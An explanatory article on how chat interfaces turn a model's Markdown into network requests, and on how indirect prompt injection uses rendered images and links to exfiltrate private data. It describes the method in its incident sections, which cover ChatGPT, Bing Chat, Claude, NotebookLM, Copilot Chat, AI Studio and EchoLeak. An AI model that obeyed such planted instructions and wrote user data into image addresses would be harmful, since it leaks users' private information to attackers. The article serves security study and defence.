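# How Chat Interfaces Turn a Model's Text into Actions: Rendered Links, Images and Code

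## What happens between a model's output and the screen

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text that people rarely see in its raw form. An *interface* (also called a client), such as a web page, phone app, code editor or messaging app, takes this text and displays it. The interface turns symbols into headings and bold type, makes addresses clickable, and inserts pictures where the text indicates. To show a picture, it usually has to request the file from another computer on the internet, and that request can carry information out of the conversation. Since 2023, security researchers have repeatedly shown, in many products, that an outsider can use these requests to obtain a user's private data.

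### From tokens to a web page

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a company's sales went last year, and the screen shows two sentences and a chart. The model wrote only text, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In place of the chart, it wrote a line of notation giving the address of an image on a server, and the interface fetched the image and displayed it.

The notation is usually Markdown. John Gruber, with help from Aaron Swartz, released it in 2004 as a way to write structured documents in plain text, along with a script that converted them to HTML, the language of web pages (MacFarlane, 2019, *CommonMark Spec*). Asterisks around a word make it bold, and a hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading. For a link, the writer puts the visible words in square brackets and the address in round brackets after them. An image takes the same form with an exclamation mark in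 front, but the browser later handles it very differently from a link.

The *renderer* is the part of the interface that performs the conversion. It does not reject anything as badly formed, because any sequence of characters is a valid document under the CommonMark specification. The same answer can produce a picture in one app and stray brackets in another, because programmers wrote dozens of Markdown converters in the decade after 2004, some with their own extensions.

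The IETF's *The text/markdown Media Type* (2016), which registered Markdown as an official internet format, describes a family of plain-text notations that software can optionally convert to HTML. The risk depends on whether the software converts the text. The registry entry at IANA, which lists such formats, calls Markdown "relatively harmless" when a program treats it as plain text, since a text editor only has to display the characters.

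Once the renderer has produced HTML, the browser displays it (phone apps contain a component that does the same job). HTML uses addresses to link to other documents and to include images, video, sound, scripts and other whole pages in the current one, according to MDN's *What is a URL?*, a reference page for web developers. A link does nothing until somebody clicks it, but the browser normally requests an image from its server without waiting for the user, because it cannot draw the page properly without the file. Such a request is an *automatic fetch*. In the sales example, the browser, not the model, requests the chart from its server and displays it below the two sentences.

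### What a web address carries

A web address, or URL, has several parts, which MDN compares to the lines of a postal address. The address of the sales chart might break down like this:

| Part | In the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | The protocol the browser uses for the request |
| Domain | `charts.example` | The server to contact |
| Path | `/sales.png` | The file or other resource on that server |
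| Query string | `?year=2025&region=north` | Extra values for the server |
| Fragment | `#summary` | A position within the document; the browser does not send it |

The query string, which matters most here, starts at the question mark and holds name-value pairs separated by ampersands. Each server has its own rules for these values, and according to MDN, the only reliable way to find out whether a server uses them is to ask its owner. A server that ignores `region=north` and returns the same picture to everyone still receives that text.

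It would probably have kept them, too. Websites commonly record the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI explained in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), and whoever runs the server can read the record. Web engineers have long warned about this. The HTTP standard, published in its current form in 2022 by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes addresses as "intended to be shared, not secured" and advises against putting anything sensitive in them. MITRE's *CWE-598*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, adds that a query string may stay in the browser's history or be passed to other sites. OWASP's *Information exposure through query strings in url* lists the same places of exposure for HTTPS as for unencrypted HTTP. HTTPS hides the query string from eavesdroppers along the way, but the server has to decrypt the request to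 answer it.

The usual remedy is to send sensitive values in the body of a request instead of the address. This doesn't work for an ordinary image, because the browser loads it with a request that has no body. It also depends on a site's programmers deciding what goes into the address, whereas in a chat the model writes the address from whatever text it has available. If the model replaced `north` with the town the user mentioned ten messages ago, the owner of the chart server would learn the name of the town. The user may want that if they chose the chart service, but it is a leak if the server belongs to a stranger.

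### What the model has in front of it

How much could leak depends on the *context window*, the text a model can use to produce the next token. The user's latest question is often a small part of it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists the rest: the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation, material the system has retrieved, and the model's own reasoning, all in one continuous stream of tokens.

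Products keep adding to this stream. An assistant connected to a mailbox adds emails, one with access to a company's storage adds documents, and a coding assistant may read files that hold passwords. Many chatbots keep a memory, which is a set of notes about the user that carries over between conversations. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who collects reports of AI data leaks on his blog, counts these memories as private data even in a chat with no mailbox attached. In a case he described in July 2026, a user's name, home city and employer leaked from such memories alone.

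### Instructions that arrive as data

This is worrying mainly because people other than the user and the developer can also tell the model what to do. They do it through *prompt injection*, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions its developer or user did not intend it to follow. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

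In direct prompt injection, the person typing is the attacker and tries to override the developer's instructions. Willison prefers the term jailbreaking for tricking a model into saying something embarrassing, and he complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem. In *indirect prompt injection*, the user is the victim. An attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read later, such as a web page, an email or a passage the user pastes into the chat. The attacker needs no access to the victim's account. *Not what you've signed up for*, by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, introduced the idea in February 2023 and showed that it worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and against code-completion tools.

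David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a mild example in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant has hidden a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve the application. The recruiter doesn't notice the sentence, but the model processes it with the rest of the CV, and the applicant gets an interview.

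Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes a similar fix in the telephone network. Telephone exchanges once received control signals over the same line as the voice, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. In the 1980s a new standard prevented this by moving the signals to a separate channel. David C argues that language models can't be fixed this way, because inside the model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'". He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

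Chat products do label their text. Before the conversation reaches the model, software inserts reserved markers that show where each message begins and whether it came from the developer, the user, the model or a *tool* (a function such as web search that the model can call). Nobody can produce a genuine marker by typing it. Developers also train models to rank these sources, so that a user's request outweighs anything in a web page. Large models still misread the markers. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading them is easy enough that a tiny two-layer network could do it.

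Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called role probes, to read from a model's internal activity which source the model attributes a piece of text to. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the probes gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all labels removed and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as the user's words. The attribution depended on the style of the writing, and the labels had almost no effect. Confusion about the source of text also predicted leaks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

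Edelman and colleagues trace the fault to training. In ordinary conversations, a user's message is labeled as the user's and also sounds like a user, so a model that relies on the sound is right in nearly every case, and training doesn't push it to rely on the label instead. The two cues conflict only when an attacker makes them. In the researchers' own set of simulated office and household tasks, every model tested except Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the task more than 95% of the time when text inside a tool's output imitated a user's message. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time. On a public set of harmful tasks, Claude Opus 5 complied 28.6% of the time when the user asked and 29.7% when the request came from a tool's output, so its refusals depended on the task and hardly at all on who was asking. The attacker in these tests could insert any text without a filter, so the figures show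 how badly models track sources, not how likely an attack is to succeed against a finished product.

Some researchers want to change the model itself. An ordinary model represents a word the same way whether it appears in an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the numerical representation of data, so that data and instructions differ from the first layer on. The altered models separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training. Edelman and colleagues could detect impersonated users almost perfectly with their own probes. Both results suggest that the problem can be solved in principle, but neither gives builders of chat products a model that reliably ignores planted instructions. For now, builders have to assume that some of those instructions will work.

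### Three conditions for a leak

A planted instruction does not by itself get data out. Security engineers call the transfer of private data to someone not entitled to it *exfiltration*, and Willison argued in June 2025 that it becomes possible when a system combines three things, which he named the "lethal trifecta":

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
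- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off.

This kind of theft requires an assistant that can access private data, reads content an attacker can write, and has a way to send data out. If the assistant reads hostile web pages but has no access to private data, there is nothing to steal. If it has private data but reads only what its user writes, an attacker can't give it instructions. An assistant that has private data and reads hostile pages but can't send anything out may still mislead its user or delete a file, but it can't leak the data.

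Most discussion of the trifecta concerns tools. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that met all three conditions by itself because it could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes. A chatbot without tools can also meet all three. Suppose a user has talked about their salary in a plain chat and then pastes in an article for the model to summarise. The conversation is private, and the article may contain a planted instruction. If the model's summary includes an image whose address contains the salary, the interface renders the image, the browser requests that address, and the salary is recorded in a stranger's log.

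Willison calls this Markdown exfiltration and describes it as a common form of the attack. It is also among the oldest. Security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls reporting it to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023 in his Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. In a 2025 paper on agent security that Willison quotes, Google's engineers name image addresses as a way for data to escape and call for thorough checks in the rendering component.

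According to Willison, companies promptly fixed almost all the leaks of this general kind that researchers reported in about fifteen products between 2023 and 2025, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. The other two conditions are harder to remove, because people connect an assistant to their email so that it can read private messages, and many of those messages come from strangers.

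## Why rendered text counts as an action

People who build and study language models usually separate the text a model writes from the actions it takes, such as searching the web or sending an email. A leak through an image falls between the two, because the model writes only text and the browser sends the request that leaks the data. Whether that request counts as an action by the AI system is partly a question of definition, but it matters in practice because developers test a system for the things they believe it can do.

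### Actions in reinforcement learning

The usual definition of an action comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which decisions work best. The program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes the interaction as a series of steps. At each step, the agent receives a representation of the environment's state *s* and selects an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). An action can be as small as a voltage applied to a robot's motor or as large as a decision to go to graduate school. In both cases, the agent chooses the action, and what happens next can depend on that choice.

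Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, apply this framework to language models. They divide what a model can do into two sets:

`A_agent = A_text ∪ A_action`

The set `A_text` contains ordinary language, and `A_action` contains commands, such as a call to a search engine or a move in a simulated world, that the model usually encloses in special markers. According to the survey, only the commands can change the environment.

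This is accurate when an interface only displays the model's characters. When the interface loads images, a line of ordinary text makes the browser send a request, which a server logs. Zhang and colleagues also write that text doesn't "directly" alter the outside world. An image request is arguably an indirect effect, but so is a tool call, where the model writes characters and a program recognises them as a command and sends the search query. An image request works the same way, except that the program is a Markdown renderer, which isn't listed as a tool.

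### The effective action space

The idea can be stated exactly. Let *y* be an output, *Y* the set of all outputs the model could write, and *s* the state of the interface, which includes the user's settings and whether the device is online. When the renderer *r* converts *y*, it may cause *side effects*, which are any consequences of an output other than somebody reading it, such as a network request or a script that runs. Write *r*(*y*, *s*) for these effects. The *effective action space* is the set of all effects that the model could bring about by varying its output:

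`A(r, s) = { r(y, s) : y ∈ Y }`

Because the renderer appears in the formula, the same model has different action spaces in different interfaces. If *r* only prints characters, then *r*(*y*, *s*) is empty for every *y*, and the model can only inform or mislead its reader. If *r* loads images from any server, the space contains a separate effect for every image address the model can write, because a request containing `region=north` gives the server different information from one containing `region=south`. A developer who turns on image support therefore gives the model an enormous number of new actions without changing the model.

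The formula covers which actions are possible but not how likely they are. Likelihood depends on the model's *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for how an agent selects its actions. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two. The researchers built a small web application whose assistant could send requests from the company's own server, then ran five attack scenarios against it with seven models. Some models were much easier to manipulate than others. The researchers concluded that the vulnerability comes from the application's design, while the chance of a successful attack depends strongly on the model. They tested tool calls, not rendering, but the same division should hold for a chat page that loads images. A better-trained model may use a dangerous action less often, but the action stays available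 until somebody changes the interface.

### One answer in four displays

In this example, the earlier answer about last year's sales has `region=north` in its chart's address. The user chose this chart service, so nobody is stealing anything. The model's output is identical in all four displays below, which are compared only by the number of requests the chart server receives.

A plain-text viewer shows the line of notation unchanged, including the brackets, and sends no request. Another app turns the address into a clickable link instead of loading the picture, so the browser makes one request only if the user clicks. A web chat that renders images makes one request as soon as the answer appears. A messaging app that makes *link previews* also makes one request without a click, because it finds the address in the message and fetches what it needs to show a small picture under the text. If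 the user then opens the link, that causes another request.

| Display | What the user sees | Requests before a click | Requests after a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text viewer | The notation itself | 0 | Nothing to click |
| App that shows images as links | A link | 0 | 1 |
| Web chat that renders images | The chart | 1 | No click needed |
| Messaging app with previews | A link and a small picture | 1 | 2 |

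Each of these requests carries `region=north`. The counts also depend on the state *s*. The web chat's count falls to zero if the user has turned off remote images there or the device is offline, even though the model's text is the same.

### When effects happen and who misses them

The web chat and the messaging app cause *automatic* effects, which only require the user to have the answer on the screen. The link causes a *user-triggered* effect. McHugh (2026) makes the same distinction in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, in a scheme for recording attacks that lists requests a browser sends because it renders a Markdown image separately from links a victim has to click.

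Some effects are *delayed*. Software may save an answer and display it later, perhaps in another program and to another person. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian mention reports, support tickets, comments and chat histories as places where a model's output can be stored. An engineer may also open it in a log viewer months later. The text *y* stays the same, but the renderer and the state change. If a chat page, a ticket system and a log viewer all display one answer, its total effects are *r*₁(*y*, *s*₁), *r*₂(*y*, *s*₂) and *r*₃(*y*, *s*₃) combined. The developer of the chat page can normally check only *r*₁.

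A model receives and produces tokens, and unless the developer has described the interface, its context may not show whether an image will load. Experiments are needed to find out how much models can infer about their interface. They also lack a kind of feedback that other agents have. *Agents and Environments*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's AI textbook, describes a household agent that orders twelve rolls of toilet paper. The order may fail because the shop has run out, but the agent can find out by monitoring the stock at home. A chat model usually gets no report that a browser requested an image, let alone what the request contained.

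Developers know that their interface loads images, but they tend to think of this as formatting. Markdown support makes answers easier to read and often comes as a ready-made component. *A New Era in LLM Security* (2024) examined the handover from model to display as a step that needs its own restrictions. The researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4 interface passed image links from the model straight to the page without checking what the images showed. They warned that private data could also leak this way.

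People who test models for dangerous behaviour can miss the effects of rendered text because they mostly read the text itself. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach underestimates the risk. In its experiments, an agent gave harmless-looking answers while sending private data elsewhere.

### Whether the model or the interface acts

The model in these examples only writes text, and the browser sends the request because the people who built the browser and the chat page decided that it should. The text still has an effect, just as a control program's output does when other equipment carries it out. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a program controls a robot arm, and its actions are the voltages applied to the motors. In another, a program sets target temperatures for a vat of bacteria, and separate control systems switch the heating on and off.

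Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors as part of its environment, and an animal's muscles too. Their rule is that anything the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, however much the agent knows about it. By this rule, the renderer is part of the environment, the text is the action, and the request is a consequence of the text. The objection therefore places the boundary correctly, but it doesn't support the claim that text leaves the environment unchanged.

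According to the same chapter, the boundary between agent and environment can also lie in different places for different purposes. One of its exercises is to decide whether a driver's actions are movements of the steering wheel, forces where the tyres meet the road, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, likewise notes that researchers can formulate the same learning problem differently depending on how they treat a processing step before the main program. *Agents and Environments* divides an agent into a controller, which issues commands, and a body, whose *actuators* convert the commands into actions. This division suits chat products, where the model would be the controller and the renderer an actuator. The same text lists "displaying information" among an agent's possible actions, next to sending a command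 to a website.

For security, it makes sense to treat the model and the interface as one system, because an attacker needs both. This use of "action" implies nothing about the model's intent or whether it deserves blame. The objection does point to a practical defense, though. If the interface sends the request, a developer can block it there, even when the model writes a bad address.

### The confused deputy

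Programmers faced the same puzzle about responsibility long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers there could run a *compiler*, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file where it should save debugging information. Because the compiler also kept statistics, Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which held the company's billing records too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

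Hardy finds no good candidate for blame. The code was supposed to write to whatever file the customer named. Refusing files in other directories would have broken legitimate uses, and checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files unprotected. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular file.

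A Markdown renderer can reasonably load every image when the author of a page chose the images. Doing so becomes dangerous when the text comes from a model that has read both a stranger's web page and the user's private messages. The model can write an image link that combines an address from the stranger's page with data from the conversation, and the browser sends that data to the address when it loads the image. This can happen even when each component works as its programmers intended.

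Writers on AI security disagree about what the deputy is. McHugh quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Lan and colleagues argue that the confusion has changed since Hardy's time. Hardy's compiler mixed up whose authority it was using, whereas a model confuses what its user wants with instructions on a web page. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian apply the term only to some systems with tools. But even in a chat without tools, the browser is a deputy, because it can reach any server and does so on behalf of whoever wrote the address.

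Hardy's solution was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. Knowing the name of the billing file would then not be enough for a customer to make the compiler write to it. With most rendered images, by contrast, anybody who can get an address into the text can use the browser's permission to contact it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later gave the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They related it to information-flow integrity, which broadly requires that untrusted data not influence trusted operations. In a chat, choosing which server the browser contacts would be one of those operations.

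### What a click changes

Some effects of rendered text are automatic, so they can't be attributed to a user's click. A link does require a click, but the user chooses only whether to open the page. The model has already written the address, which the visible words of a Markdown link need not resemble. If the address behind "full sales report" contains a salary figure from earlier in the conversation, someone who clicks on it has agreed to visit the site but not to disclose the salary.

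Tools have a similar problem. According to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of a common standard for connecting assistants to outside services, one weakness is that users can't see all the values an assistant passes to a tool.

Lan and colleagues consider the related reply that people who ask for a summary of an untrusted page accept some risk. They answer that a page can look respectable to people and still contain instructions planted in parts that only software reads. Some assistants also fetch any address that appears in a conversation, even if nobody asked them to.

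A click still gives the user a chance to hesitate, and an attacker has to persuade the user as well as the model. In the formula, the click is a change in the state *s* that the model can encourage but not make, so it is reasonable to count user-triggered effects separately. They can also be treated as less severe than automatic ones, provided that the user could see where the link led and what it would send.

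### Effects on readers and effects on programs

The hardest objection to answer is that all text can have effects. Bad medical advice can injure someone, and a convincing lie can lead someone to lose their savings. If having effects makes text an action, then calling rendered text an action doesn't distinguish it from anything else a model writes.

The definition of a side effect leaves out anything that happens because somebody reads the text, since those effects depend on the reader's judgement. A reader can doubt a claim, look it up or ignore it. A renderer that loads images sends a request every time the text contains the right notation, however odd the address looks.

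Security specialists already make roughly this distinction. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, a community that publishes a ranked list of risks for applications built on language models, has an entry called *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* for output that reaches other software without enough checking. The project distinguishes this from overreliance, in which people trust a model's answers too much. In *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) matched the whole 2025 list to MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. They matched improper output handling to two known weaknesses, including a failure to encode output properly for the program that receives it. They found no direct equivalent for misinformation, because it arises from what models generate and not from a programming mistake.

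Agents make this line harder to draw. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's analysis of the newest list, the misinformation entry now covers wrong answers that lead to a tool call or a faulty action in another system. Security practitioners had voted misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in a collection of real incidents. An AI agent reading another agent's output responds to the meaning of the text, as a person would, but no person has a chance to intervene, so for security purposes the agent is better classed with programs. A lie that a thousand people believe may still do far more damage than a side effect such as a leaked address, but encoding or blocking part of the output won't prevent the lie.

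### The older rule from web security

Web developers have dealt with dangerous text for decades. In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker puts a script in text that a website will display to other people, such as a comment under an article. If the site inserts the comment into its page unchanged, each visitor's browser runs the script as though the site had written it. The script may then be able to read the data that keeps the visitor logged in. Sites prevent this by *encoding* the comment, which means replacing characters that have a special function in HTML so that the browser displays them instead of treating them as code. The general rule is that a program should not trust input that came from an untrusted source.

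Prompt injection makes a language model an untrusted source in this sense. The OWASP GenAI Security Project advises developers to treat the model "as any other user" and to encode its output before it reaches the browser. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also see this as an old flaw that attackers can exploit in a new way. They cite a demonstration against the chat service DeepSeek in which a prompt led the model to write a script. The script could do no harm until the chat page ran it as code, with access to the user's login token.

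In the 2026 edition of its list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth. Invicti reports that the entry now explicitly covers interfaces that automatically fetch outside resources mentioned in a model's output. A vote among practitioners determines three quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases determine the rest. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks having become more urgent. Leaks through rendering may not have become rarer, since an entry drops whenever others rise above it. The new wording shows that the list's maintainers regard an automatic fetch as a way for data to escape.

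Steve Wilson, who founded the list (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026), argues that developers should assume AI will sometimes be fooled and should enforce limits on what it can access and do.

Image leaks differ from cross-site scripting in two ways. A news site has no reason to let commenters run scripts, so it can encode their comments without losing a feature. Many chat products are meant to show charts and photographs, so encoding every image would remove a feature people use. An image leak also requires no script. The notation is valid, the picture may be genuine, and the private data sits in an ordinary part of the address, so a *sanitizer* that removes only executable code will let the image through.

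## Images that load by themselves

Since 2023, security researchers have demonstrated image leaks in products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The companies usually fixed them, taking between a day and eight months, but similar leaks kept appearing in newer products and through gaps in earlier fixes. In late 2025, Microsoft and Google each rejected a report of an image leak in a programming tool, and researchers still dispute the companies' reasons.

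### What makes an image useful to an attacker

Images load without a click, so avoiding strange links doesn't protect the user. An attacker plants text that leads the model to write an image address containing private material. The browser then requests the image, and the attacker reads the address in the server's log.

A request for an image can leak data even if no picture appears. The security company Checkmarx reports in *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* that when it demonstrated a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, the request went out although the conversation showed no picture. An attacker can also return a real picture that is too small to notice. Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, used a single-pixel image in an early attack on ChatGPT, as Willison (2023) reported in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. Marketers have long put similar pixels in emails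 to find out who opens them.

The leak may also come some time after the model reads the planted text, which makes it harder for a user to connect the two. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes Johann Rehberger's demonstration against Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. A web page took control of the conversation at once, but the image appeared only a couple of exchanges later. A comment or an advertisement on the page would have been enough to steal other data from it.

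### The first reports and fixes

Samoilenko found the ChatGPT leak in late March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later. In Samoilenko's version, a website added instructions to any text a visitor copied from it, and the attack relied on the visitor carelessly pasting that text into ChatGPT. OpenAI's new plugins made the attack easier. They let ChatGPT read web pages and video transcripts, so a website could supply the instructions directly and obtain the chat history. Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 April. According to his post *ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI told him after some discussion that image rendering was a feature and that it planned no changes.

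OpenAI began fixing the leak in December 2023, a day after Rehberger demonstrated it live with a consenting volunteer. The web version of ChatGPT started checking with an OpenAI server that an image address was safe before loading it. Each app has to make this check itself, and the iPhone app did not. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger reported that small amounts of data could still leak through the web version too. Willison (2023), in a post with the same title, called the fix "half-baked" because OpenAI hadn't simply blocked images from outside domains. The Hacker News reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT was still automatically fetching images whose addresses came from web pages it had summarised.

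Microsoft responded faster, telling Rehberger on 15 June 2023 that it had fixed the Bing Chat leak he reported on 8 April. His old attacks no longer worked, at least partly because of a new *Content Security Policy*, a set of rules that a website sends to the browser about where images, scripts and other resources may come from. The policy allowed images from four Microsoft domains, so Bing Chat could still display pictures it had created for the user.

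In July 2023, Rehberger showed that a file uploaded to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, could leak the user's earlier messages. Anthropic took two weeks to change the interface so that it displayed a "Show Image" button instead of loading images automatically, according to Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. A user could still press the button without knowing what the image's address contained, and Rehberger hoped for a better fix later.

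Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents that users upload. Rehberger imagined a company using it to analyse a customer list after one customer had written instructions into her own profile description. When the user asked about that customer, the answer included an image whose address contained the previous customer's email and code. A variation leaked sales figures from a separate document. Both attacks required only the ability to edit one field that the company would later load into NotebookLM, not access to the company's account.

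Rehberger reported this to Google on 4 December 2023. Google confirmed the problem but hadn't fixed it after 132 days, so he published it, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*. Google deployed a fix within days, on 18 April 2024, according to Willison's collection *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*. The collection also covers similar leaks in Google's Bard and the writing assistant Writer.

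A few months later, a flaw was reported in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers from the Microsoft-owned code-hosting site. Instructions in a source file could make the assistant send private data through an image. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* dates the report to 25 February 2024 and the confirmed fix to 12 June. Rehberger had the impression that the chat no longer rendered Markdown images at all, while Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, described a narrower change that blocked only images from untrusted domains.

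In August 2024, Rehberger found a leak in Google AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. In his example, a manager uploaded a set of performance reviews without knowing that one employee's file contained instructions. Those instructions made the model summarise every other employee's review and send out each summary using a separate transparent image one pixel wide. The same attack worked when Rehberger put the instructions in the frames of a video. Google gave him no date for a fix through its official reporting channel, so he contacted a Google employee publicly on X. Within 24 hours, AI Studio was displaying the image notation as text, according to Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio*.

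| Product | Reported | Fixed | Change to the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | Images load only from a few Microsoft domains |
| ChatGPT | 9 April 2023 | December 2023, partly | The web version checks an address before loading the image |
| Claude | 12 July 2023 | 26 July 2023 | The user clicks to show an image |
| NotebookLM | 4 December 2023 | 18 April 2024 | Google closed the image leak |
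| GitHub Copilot Chat | 25 February 2024 | 12 June 2024 | Images from untrusted domains no longer load |
| Google AI Studio | August 2024 | Within 24 hours of a public message | Image notation appears as text |

All the fixes whose workings are known changed the interface, not the model. How quickly a company fixed a leak seems to have depended more on its priorities than on the engineering. Google fixed AI Studio within a day once the right person heard about the leak, but its NotebookLM had gone more than four months without a fix.

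The fixes also didn't always last. Rehberger thought the AI Studio leak might be an old one that had returned, but he also suspected it had been there all along, because Google had never given AI Studio a Content Security Policy. In June 2025, a year after the earlier fix to GitHub Copilot Chat, a researcher at Legit Security found another image leak there. It exposed source code from private projects and received a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. This time the request got past the Content Security Policy through GitHub's own infrastructure, and GitHub then disabled images in Copilot Chat completely, according to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*.

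### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, is a more attractive target than most chatbots because it can reach much of a company's data. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches their mailbox, stored files, internal company sites and Teams chats, and adds the relevant passages to the model's context window. An outsider with no access to the company's Copilot can still send an employee an email that Copilot may later retrieve.

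Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs discovered that one such email was enough to steal data. They called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is their account of it. The email contained instructions and covered enough office topics to turn up in response to many ordinary questions. When an employee asked one of them, the model read the email, picked out sensitive information from the rest of its context, and wrote an image address that contained it. The browser then requested the image, sending the information as part of the address.

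Microsoft had anticipated most of these steps, and the attack had to get past four layers of defence:

- A *classifier*, a program trained to recognise prompt injection, screened the email. It let the email through because the instructions appeared to address a human reader.
- Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the company, but the filter didn't recognise every form that Markdown allows.
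- A Content Security Policy restricted images to listed domains. One Microsoft service on the list would itself fetch content from other servers.
- Copilot normally shows which documents an answer relies on. The email persuaded the model to leave it out of these references, so the employee would have had trouble tracing the cause.

Engineers can repair a filter that misses some notation or remove a service from a list, but the classifier is harder to fix. Ravia notes that prompt injections vary endlessly in topic, tone and language, and that good training sets of real examples are scarce. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend stricter filtering and security policies, along with controls based on where text came from. These controls would prevent a stranger's email from directing the model to a confidential file, even if the email seemed innocent.

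Aim called EchoLeak the first known *zero-click* attack on an AI agent, meaning a leak that requires nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question, because the email was harmless until Copilot retrieved it. The Bing Chat image had also loaded without a click two years earlier. Ravia argues that EchoLeak was new because, in previous attacks, either victims had to direct the chatbot to a hostile page or file themselves, or the attacker could obtain only certain data. EchoLeak did make it easier for an attacker to reach people, although the leak happened in the same way.

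Ravia also proposed a new term, "LLM scope violation", for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He argued that precise names lead to precise defences, as when programmers distinguished stack overflows from other memory errors and built protection specifically against them. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, saw no need for the term. He had seen the same pattern in a dozen products, and thought the cause was a familiar fault, that models can't take the source of their text into account. The NotebookLM attack, which used one customer's profile to obtain another customer's details, fits Ravia's definition. The term doesn't describe a new kind of leak, but it may still be useful to engineers who design access controls.

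Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, after spending about three months working out how Copilot operated. Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found related problems in May. Aim published its findings on 11 June, once Microsoft had fixed everything. Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, told Fortune that five months was very long for a flaw like this, and that the fix took that long partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). As far as Aim knew, companies using Copilot had no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack in the meantime.

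### SearchLeak

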